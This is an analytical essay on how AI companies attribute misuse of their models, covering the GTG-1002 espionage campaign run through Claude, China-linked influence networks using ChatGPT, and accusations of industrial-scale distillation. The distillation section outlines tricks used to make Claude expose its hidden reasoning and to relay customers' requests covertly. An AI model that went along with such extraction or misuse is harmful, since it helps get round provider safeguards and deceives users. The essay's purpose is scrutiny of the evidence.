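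- **Infrastructure and behaviour.** Klein said that both overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-backed groups. Graham referred to technical evidence from the network of relays through which the hackers reached Claude, and which hid where they were. Neither identified the earlier groups or described the overlap.
- **Targets.** Klein thought the choice of targets fitted the goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.
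- **Office hours.** The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks and had weekends off.
- **A holiday.** Activity stopped during a Chinese holiday.

Klein added that there was other evidence which he could not divulge.

The last two clues mainly help to establish where the hackers worked, since employees of a private hacking firm in China would keep the same hours and take the same holidays as the ministry's officials. The conclusion that the group served the state has to rest on the infrastructure, the targets and whatever Klein withheld. The targets are weak evidence because many countries' spies, and many ordinary thieves, want to break into technology companies and banks. Readers cannot judge whether these targets were more distinctive because they don't know which organisations were on the list.

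It would also help to know which holiday it was. Taiwan celebrates the Mid-Autumn Festival too, so a pause then would be weaker evidence of a link to mainland China than a pause on China's National Day. But in 2025 the public holidays for both fell in October, and the previous public holiday had ended in early June. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September, within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm, and investigated for ten days. The pause may have come earlier in the accounts' history or on a lesser anniversary. Anthropic could resolve this by giving the date.

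The meaning of "state-sponsored" is also uncertain. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argues that GTG-1002 fits a familiar Chinese pattern, in which hacking groups operate as businesses, break into many organisations and sell what they steal to government and commercial customers. If GTG-1002 worked this way, the government may have been a customer that gave no instructions, which would be a looser tie than "sponsored" suggests. Graham's written testimony variously described the group as sponsored by, backed by and affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. These are different relationships, and the party is not the ministry whose goals Klein mentioned.

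### How clues add up

Investigators seldom put numbers on an attribution, but invented numbers can show how the reasoning works. For each clue, the investigator estimates how probable it would be if the hackers were a Chinese state-backed group, and how probable it would be if they were anyone else. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the clue should shift the odds. A clue that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not shift them. GTG-1002's use of open-source tools probably has a ratio close to 1 because, as Just Security notes, Russian criminals or North Korean thieves could have used the same tools.

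| Clue (invented figures) | If Chinese and state-backed | If anyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure overlaps with known Chinese groups | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Targets suit Chinese intelligence | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Chinese office hours | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Pause on a Chinese holiday | 40% | 10% | 4 |

If the investigator thinks, before considering the clues, that there is a 10% chance the hackers are a Chinese state-backed group, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Although none of the clues is strong on its own, the four ratios multiply to 240, which raises the odds to 240 to 9, a probability of about 96%.

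This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, and the office hours and the holiday are not. People who work Chinese office hours will probably take Chinese holidays, whoever employs them. Suppose that, among groups with those hours, 80% of the state-backed ones would pause on the holiday, and so would 67% of the others, since most of them are Chinese too. Once the investigator knows the hours, the ratio for the holiday is only 1.2, and the odds fall to 72 to 9, a probability of 89%. The investigator had counted largely the same fact twice, which made the chance of a mistake look like 4% when it was 11%. Treating the lunch breaks and free weekends as two more clues would cause the same error.

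A *false flag* is an operation disguised as somebody else's. In 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the code seemed to match the work of North Korean hackers, until researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the match. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Suppose the example includes a 1% initial chance of a false flag, meaning that someone is deliberately imitating a Chinese state-backed group, and that such an imitator would produce all four clues half the time. Once all four clues are seen, the probability that the group is genuine is 72%, down from 89% without the possibility of a false flag, and the probability that it is an imitator rises from 1% to 19%. The imitator's probability rises because it is trying to look typical and so is more likely to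 show all four clues than a genuine group, which on these figures would show them only about a fifth of the time.

Some clues are also easier to fake than others. Keeping Chinese office hours is much easier than getting control of servers that a known Chinese group has used. The infrastructure is therefore probably the most valuable of the four clues, but Anthropic disclosed the least about it. Anthropic had a reason to withhold the details, which would help imitators and show the real group what to change. As a result, the public knows most about the clues that are easiest to fake. Nothing Anthropic disclosed suggests that GTG-1002 was a false flag, and someone who only wanted to embarrass China could have chosen a simpler way to do it.

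### What "high confidence" means

In a shorter summary on its website, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It did not define "high confidence", a phrase security firms have borrowed from intelligence agencies.

US intelligence agencies use separate terms for how probable something is and how good the basis for the judgment is. Words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" express probability. Levels of confidence describe the evidence and reasoning:

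- **High confidence** generally means that the judgment rests on good information from several sources.
- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is credible and plausible, but that too little of it is corroborated.
- **Low confidence** means that the information is scanty, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability.

A person who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone at a party may think a stranger is probably a doctor, but have low confidence in that guess because it rests on one overheard remark. A judgment made with high confidence can still be wrong.

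"High confidence" does not give readers a probability or show which parts of the conclusion Anthropic was most sure of. The company might have been very sure that the operators worked in China, fairly sure that they served the state, and unsure which body they answered to. It could have told readers much more, without revealing any evidence, by giving a separate confidence level for each claim. No common standard required this, although people had proposed standards of evidence by late 2026.

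It also helps when a company links its findings to a group that others have studied. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) described its attribution of another actor, GTG-20006, as consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Researchers who have their own files on Midnight Blizzard can compare them with Anthropic's description. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 cited no government or other firm that had reached the same conclusion.

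### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, that the techniques it described were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", and that it gave defenders nothing to act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a security consultant who said the report also lacked hints about the attribution and scored it "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article carried by the University of Melbourne, compared the report with a recent one on Chinese state-backed espionage by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners. The CISA report included detailed indicators, while Anthropic's gave readers no way to check whether the same hackers had been in their networks.

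Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but said "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Anthropic had also notified affected organisations directly.

This answer is reasonable for the known victims and the large companies, but it does little for a regional hospital or a small chemical firm that has no agreement with Anthropic. If existing security software can detect the techniques, as Beaumont also argued, such organisations may not have lost much, but the addresses of the relay servers would still have been useful to them. Mandiant faced the same choice in 2013 and published its indicators.

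If Anthropic had published the indicators, researchers could have compared the addresses with those of known Chinese groups and tested Klein's claim of an overlap. Because it shared them privately, only its chosen partners can do this, and the public does not learn whether any of them disagreed. Publication still would not have settled who was responsible, because a network administrator who found one of the addresses in a log would learn that the hackers had been there but not who employed them.

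Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. She also wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic had partly answered the question about intervention with its decision points and worked examples. Graham added in testimony that the operation had not used any fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the prompts, because other attackers could have used them as instructions. That reason doesn't apply to simple counts, such as how many of the passwords Claude reported actually worked, or how many intrusions failed for lack of a usable weakness.

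The criticism that the hackers used ordinary tools is less persuasive. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) argues that the innovation is the framework and that the choice of tools matters little. The campaign looked to Uren like a research project on using AI in espionage, and researchers would naturally start with free tools. If so, the few successful intrusions are a poor measure of the campaign's importance, because the hackers were also learning how to run the next one better.

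### Why a Chinese group would use Claude

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state-backed hackers would use Claude when they could have used a private model, since a large American company was likely to notice what they were doing. In their position, she said, "I probably would not go to Claude to do that". She suggested that they had wanted to be seen, and that the operation might have been a message to Washington that Chinese hackers could now do what everyone feared.

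Graham's explanation was simpler. He said Claude was the best tool available, and in his testimony he attributed this to US restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, which he said had held back Chinese models. Uren's idea of a research project would also explain the choice, since researchers would want to learn what the strongest model could do. If GTG-1002 was a business of the kind Just Security describes, it may have wanted to get more work out of its staff and accepted the risk of losing some accounts.

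Saade's theory is hard to reconcile with the hackers' efforts to hide. According to Graham, they built a network of relays and spread their work over many accounts, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted attention. This objection relies on Anthropic's account, as does almost everything else outsiders know about the case.

Hackers who run private models don't appear in Anthropic's records. The company acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, but wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may be true, but a case from one company's service is weak evidence for it.

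### The charge of marketing

In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, a column for the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) argued that in AI marketing "the more apocalyptic the better". A report that spies preferred Claude to Chinese models such as DeepSeek also implied that Claude was better. Jones thought such disclosures had strengthened Anthropic's reputation as one of the most transparent AI companies, but cited research suggesting that vague or repeated disclosures can make customers sceptical.

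Others suspected a political motive. After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun believed that companies like Anthropic were stoking fear to obtain rules that would shut out competitors with open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He had a stake in the dispute, because Meta had released open-weight models of its own. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear.

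*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the research firm Forrester, defended AI companies' threat reports but conceded the main point against them: "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." AI companies want customers to trust them, and a report on a foiled attack shows that they can detect and stop one. But Forrester argued that such reports contain evidence nobody else could provide, since only the company that runs a model can see how attackers use it. It also thought it unfair to hold these reports to the standards of the best security firms.

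That last argument is doubtful for a report that accuses a government. A wrong accusation has the same consequences even if the company is new to threat intelligence. Only the company can see the evidence, so no competitor can correct its mistakes, which is another reason to ask for more detail.

A motive to publish is more likely to affect which cases a company selects and how it presents them, as Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay suspected of the security firms, than whether its findings are true. In a small example, the summary on Anthropic's website originally put the attack's peak speed at "thousands of requests per second". The error made the story more dramatic, but a day later the company corrected it to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate, and left a note of the change. Anthropic also disclosed that its product had invented passwords, which a pure advertisement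 would probably have left out.

The company also used the case to argue for policies it already favoured. Graham told Congress that American restrictions had forced the hackers to use an American model, which was why Anthropic could catch them, and that Congress should therefore keep advanced chips out of China. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the attribution, since an attack by a criminal gang in a country with no such restrictions would not have been evidence about export controls. Anthropic therefore had a policy interest in the culprit's identity, as well as a commercial interest in the story.

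### China's answer

China's foreign ministry responded the day after the announcement, when a Bloomberg reporter asked about the campaign, inaccurately describing it as one against Anthropic itself. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, was not familiar with the details but called the accusation groundless and without evidence. Lin added that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and that it rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025) records the brief exchange.

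The Star reported in its headline that China had "refuted" the claim, but Lin only denied it. Outsiders can learn very little from the denial, because China would probably have issued it whether or not the accusation was true. China had also called Mandiant's report groundless, although that report contained a great deal of evidence. In terms of the earlier calculation, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

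Still, Lin had a point, because Anthropic's published report contained no evidence at the time that connected the hackers to the Chinese state. China would have had nothing specific to respond to, even if it had wanted to answer in detail. Anthropic also gave China no way to see the evidence and contest it, and redress for the accused became a larger issue in 2026.

### How the finding spread

On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the case. Its letter attributed the operation to "a PRC state-sponsored group" without giving a level of confidence. The omission began with Anthropic, whose full report also states the attribution without one. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite that report, and the twelfth cites a Wall Street Journal article published on the day of the announcement. The committee called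 the case a "Partially Autonomous PRC Cyber Operation" in its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

Some reference works were more careful. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, which many security teams use as a catalogue of hacking techniques. The ATT&CK entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the operation to "a likely China nexus espionage actor". Unlike "high confidence", "likely" expresses a probability. "China nexus" is also broader than "state-sponsored", because it could include a private group with no government client. The AI Incident Database's page *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025) lists the case under a "Chinese State-Linked Operator" that "Reportedly" used Claude Code.

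Other accounts went further than Anthropic's. CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, though Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Graham wrote in his testimony that the targets belonged to foreign governments and global companies, but Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, placed them "across the United States". Lee also wrote of about 30 US targets in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS. Representative Seth Magaziner told the hearing that the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country". Andy Ogles, who co-chaired the hearing, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States.

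None of these statements independently confirms the attribution. MITRE's entry cites Anthropic's report for nearly every technique it lists, and the committee's letter relies on the same report. A reader who finds the attribution in a congressional letter, a technical catalogue and a newspaper may wrongly think that three institutions have checked it.

The hearing provided a limited check. It led Graham to explain the grounds for the attribution in more detail than the report had, and under oath, which discourages lying but cannot prevent an honest mistake. When Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks, Graham replied that the group had gone to great lengths to avoid being detected.

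Within five weeks, members were also using the company's judgment about a group of its own users to argue about American trade with China. President Trump had recently agreed to let the chip maker Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, and Magaziner asked how anyone could defend the decision "given that they just did this". When Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said that he was not familiar with the details, but that companies should have ways of sharing the information with the government.

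## 2026: accusations in which the accuser has a stake

Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to publicise GTG-1002, but the victims of that operation were other organisations. In 2026, AI companies also made accusations about harm to themselves. OpenAI exposed China-linked networks that had campaigned against data centres, which OpenAI needs, and had probably spread false claims about ChatGPT. Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of using Claude to train their own models.

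A company can profit from a true finding, so it helps to ask separately whether the finding is correct, whether the company chose to publish it because that served its interests, and what others did with it afterwards.

### Two networks that criticised American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked for short comments and images arguing that data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, were raising electricity bills for ordinary Americans. They once requested comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on an article in a genuine regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material with links to real news stories.

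The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Those clues would fit many people. Better evidence comes from the work reports they asked ChatGPT to edit, which explained how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep backups and stop Facebook from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write them. Someone who cared only about American electricity prices would have had no reason to request those insults.

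OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It did not name the company or publish the work reports. It also did not show that any of those governments had ordered the posts about data centres, so "state-linked" is a safer description than "state-backed".

The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of trying to dominate world technology. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The prompts also used terms from China's public security system, for example in requests to assess the risk to public opinion from protests and school bullying. OpenAI could not establish which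 institution the operators belonged to.

OpenAI believed that it was a target too. From late 2025, a set of X accounts posted variations on a story that a leak of their ChatGPT data had damaged their lives. OpenAI called the story entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to connect them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour on X. Some reposted a message that the network had written with ChatGPT, about American spies hacking mobile networks. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked fake, and X seems to have suspended them all without prompting from OpenAI.

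This is reasonable evidence of a common operator, although a business that sells reposts to several customers would leave similar traces. Readers also have only OpenAI's word that no data leaked. To explain why anyone would attack a private company this way, OpenAI cited a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts denigrated Lynas and other firms trying to reduce the West's dependence on Chinese rare earths. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant both documented that campaign, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible. OpenAI also noted that Chinese five-year plans had given priority to both industries, but this is weaker evidence because such plans give priority to many industries.

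Neither campaign attracted much attention. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible response. CyberScoop's article on the findings, *OpenAI*, instead reported ratings of one and two. A two would fit OpenAI's remark that "Data Center Bandwagon" had posted on several platforms.

Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that "this was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate". He said the debate already existed and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the Chinese operators had influenced it.

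### Why these two cases

As CyberScoop noted, OpenAI "is not a neutral party", since it has sought money to build data centres in the United States. But Nimmo's statement and OpenAI's description of the debate as legitimate both made the finding less useful to the industry. A company that mainly wanted to discredit its opponents would have left them out. This is a good reason to trust OpenAI's account of what the operators did, at least to the extent that its evidence supports it.

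There is more reason to suspect that self-interest affected which cases OpenAI published. Its June 2025 report had described ten cases. This one described two, both about OpenAI's own industry, and neither campaign had reached many people. OpenAI said they deserved attention because of what they revealed about Chinese intentions. It also called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", which sounds more like a submission to Congress than a threat report. The operators had made the data centre posts during the winter, but OpenAI published its report in June, a convenient time because several members of Congress were already asking about Chinese influence on the issue. However, OpenAI's previous threat report had come out in February, so an ordinary publishing schedule could also explain the delay.

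Selective publication can mislead readers even when every finding is accurate. Suppose a company discovers 20 Chinese influence operations in a year. Four attack American data centres, four boast about Chinese ones and 12 are about Taiwan. If the company publishes only the four that attack American data centres, readers will conclude that Chinese propagandists are preoccupied with them. OpenAI could address the suspicion that it publishes selectively by releasing the number of influence operations it stopped in the same months, with the subject and Breakout rating of each.

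### The larger theory about China and data centres

By the time OpenAI published its report, industry groups were already making a much bigger claim. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reported that they blamed China and its proxies for a wave of social media posts against data centres. The groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many of the posts came from China or its proxies. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. One repeated complaints that the New York Times had reported, and another was based on a real prediction by the head of the investment firm BlackRock. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers. Posing as a local page is deceptive, but the people running it could simply be after advertising money.

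Others claimed that China was paying American activists. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a story by US broadcaster NPR, looked into several of these claims. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who had invested in a huge data centre project in Utah, alleged that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. An employee of one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were involved. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years. Both organisations denied the allegation, and O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

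On 4 June, six days before OpenAI's report appeared, Representative Brett Guthrie and two Republican colleagues wrote to the administration about the same theory. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, reported that they saw "strong evidence" of Chinese influence behind at least some of the opposition to data centers. According to Gizmodo, they cited independent investigations and asked the FBI and two White House advisers for a briefing by 18 June. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the request.

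On the same day as OpenAI's report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate charities funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai (*Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). Cotton did not mention OpenAI's report but relied on "a recent report", which the Washington Free Beacon identified as one by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an organisation that mainly promotes cryptocurrency. NPR found that the institute had offered little direct evidence that a coordinated campaign existed or was having much effect.

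OpenAI did not start the congressional inquiries, but it gave supporters of the theory a documented case to cite, and some of them soon described it more strongly than OpenAI had. Five days later, FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, attributed the campaigns to "operators working on behalf of Beijing". The brief later mentioned the contractor and its provincial clients, which is closer to what OpenAI had found. It also called for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and presented the Cotton and Guthrie requests as further support for the claim that China was trying to hold back American AI, although a request for an investigation is not evidence of what the investigation would find. In July, Rep. Gooden asked the Justice Department for another inquiry, citing public reporting on state-backed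 propaganda and foreign-linked charities.

Independent researchers have found little to support the larger theory. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a Clemson University team that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR, "We haven't found much". China's networks of fake accounts were posting little about American data centres, and its state media seemed to focus more on promoting Chinese ones. Linvill could not rule out secret payments to activists or influencers, but he thought the people objecting were real and sincere.

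Opinion polls also make it unlikely that a foreign campaign created the opposition. In May, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cited a Harvard and MIT poll in which 32% were opposed and 40% in favour. The pollsters may have got different results because they asked the question differently. But even 32% is almost a third of the country, and posts that hardly anyone saw cannot explain that much opposition. Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*, reported that local officials in Guthrie's strongly Republican district were resisting data centres too.

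### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer might ask a large model to solve 10,000 programming problems and then train a smaller model to imitate the solutions. Developers often do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when somebody does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Anthropic sets the conditions for using Claude, decides who has broken them, and competes with the companies it accuses.

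According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models as early as 2024. Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had allegedly generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained to the House of Representatives about DeepSeek in the same month.

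In June, Anthropic accused the technology group Alibaba of distilling Claude through 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic made the accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, shortly before a hearing on AI, Tom's Hardware reported. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges for May to July and gave figures for four other companies.

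| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

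The daily averages are more informative than the totals because the periods differ so much. They assume that "May to July" means all three months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic did not explain how the figure of 29 million for Alibaba in the June letter relates to the 151 million in September, although the periods overlap. The campaign may have accelerated, or Anthropic may have connected more accounts to it later.

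The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it does before it answers. A model that learns from worked solutions can pick up the method as well as the answer. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags by adding the same instruction to each request. Moonshot used a more elaborate method. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, so that it can retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new conversations and persuaded Claude to turn them back into the original text.

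A fixed instruction of this kind, repeated over millions of requests, is good evidence that somebody was collecting training data. Identifying the collector is harder because the companies reached Claude through resellers, and several companies can share one reseller. These resellers, known as "transfer stations", open large numbers of accounts under false identities. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It attributed the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence" but, as with GTG-1002, did not publish the evidence others would need to check the attribution.

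Anthropic also stated that Alibaba had used the material to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its model Qwen. A company can't normally see what becomes of its model's answers, but Anthropic may have learned this because the accused companies also used Claude as a programmer. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and that Alibaba had Claude work on its internal systems for developing models. If these reports are correct, Anthropic had an unusually good view of its rivals' work. The programming also makes the figure of 151 million exchanges harder to interpret, since Anthropic did not say how many of them were ordinary programming.

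### Requests that Claude was never meant to receive

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. It said that customers who asked Kimi, Moonshot's model, a question would receive an answer written by Claude. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, then kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly picked out customers who were using its models through certain programming tools, including Claude Code, and relayed some of their requests.

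If this is true, the customers were deceived about which product they were using and where their data went. Anthropic described a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, who thought Kimi was analysing one person's movements in footage from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu. Engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek. Another DeepSeek request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

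This allegation would be easier to check than most, because a Moonshot customer with a record of a request could ask Anthropic whether it held the same text. Anthropic did not report any customer confirming a match.

The cases also widen the range of people whose data an AI company can see. Anthropic usually investigates people who chose to use Claude. Here it acquired information about the Chinese police and a Russian defence agency from people who had chosen a Chinese model, perhaps partly to keep their data away from an American company. It also acquired footage of a person under surveillance, who had not chosen to use either model.

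### How the accused companies replied

The accused companies said very little. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

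On 22 July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, to build its new Kimi K3. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quoted researchers who objected that the White House had given no justification and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

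Xian's joke is a good argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in the last stage of training, because that stage can be much shorter than the rest. It also doesn't rule out Anthropic's later allegation that Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models since May. The copyright objection is about whether distillation is theft, so it doesn't help settle whether Moonshot used distillation.

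In July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, but the second makes the denial harder to believe.

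Anthropic made its accusation to senators and did not have to prove it in court. In a lawsuit, Alibaba would normally have had a chance to see and challenge the evidence. The American companies may well have chosen lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation, as an expert on Chinese intellectual property rules told Caixin Global (2026).

### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic had a clear commercial interest. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (the units of text by which companies price their models), while Fable cost $50. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation that might reach $1 trillion. Meanwhile, its head of policy was asking Congress to respond to Alibaba by tightening controls on China's access to advanced American computing power.

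It's less clear that the accusation helped the share sale. Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, told Osmonbekov (2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*) that it might make Anthropic look strategically important, or might make investors doubt that the company could stay ahead of cheaper copies. He expected the doubts to matter more. Anthropic therefore had at least one commercial reason to keep quiet, which makes it less likely that it invented the accusation outright. It more likely wrote the June letter to influence Congress than to impress investors.

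Export controls were also an awkward remedy for the harm. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export rules, pointed out to Osmonbekov that someone who sends questions to a model over the internet is not exporting it. Restricting chips might still make it harder for Chinese companies to train on the answers. But Anthropic had already argued for chip restrictions before it accused Alibaba, including after GTG-1002, so its position was not based on the new evidence alone.

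In the September report, Anthropic also wrote that Zhipu had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, given up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. This account promotes Anthropic's newest product and makes a competitor's look worse. It is also useful to know if it is true, and Anthropic did admit that its own older model was easier to exploit.

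Critics also complained that Anthropic had itself taken other people's work. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison damages Anthropic's moral position, but Anthropic could still be right about who sent 151 million requests.

Some large American companies had the opposite interest. On 24 July, Nvidia published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The companies warned policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin Global, and argued for narrower remedies. Nvidia sells chips, and Meta and Hugging Face distribute open-weight models, so broad restrictions could hurt them. The letter was a useful check on Anthropic's policy proposals, but the signatories had no access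 to Anthropic's records and could not check the accusations.

### What the September advisory adds

The US government officially backed the accusations on 8 September, when its electronic spying agency, the NSA (2026), released an advisory on distillation with the FBI and CISA. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic published its own report two days later.

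The advisory went beyond what Anthropic had published in some respects. It covered several American companies' models. It named StepFun, which Anthropic had not, and omitted Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic had named, so the agencies did more than repeat Anthropic's list. They also challenged DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it excluded the cost of distilled data. And they judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. The agencies may have their own evidence for this. But knowing about a campaign is much less than directing it, so even on the agencies' account these were commercial campaigns that the government probably knew about, and they do not meet the usual definition of state-backed misuse.

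The advisory is less helpful as independent confirmation of who sent the requests. The Global Times objected that the agencies had provided no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies did give many details, such as which models each company had used and how it had disguised its requests, but an American AI company could have supplied almost all of these from its own records. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government on distillation since February. In April, the State Department sent its diplomats a cable naming the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February, TechRadar reported. In June, the president told agencies in a memorandum to work with AI companies against distillation.

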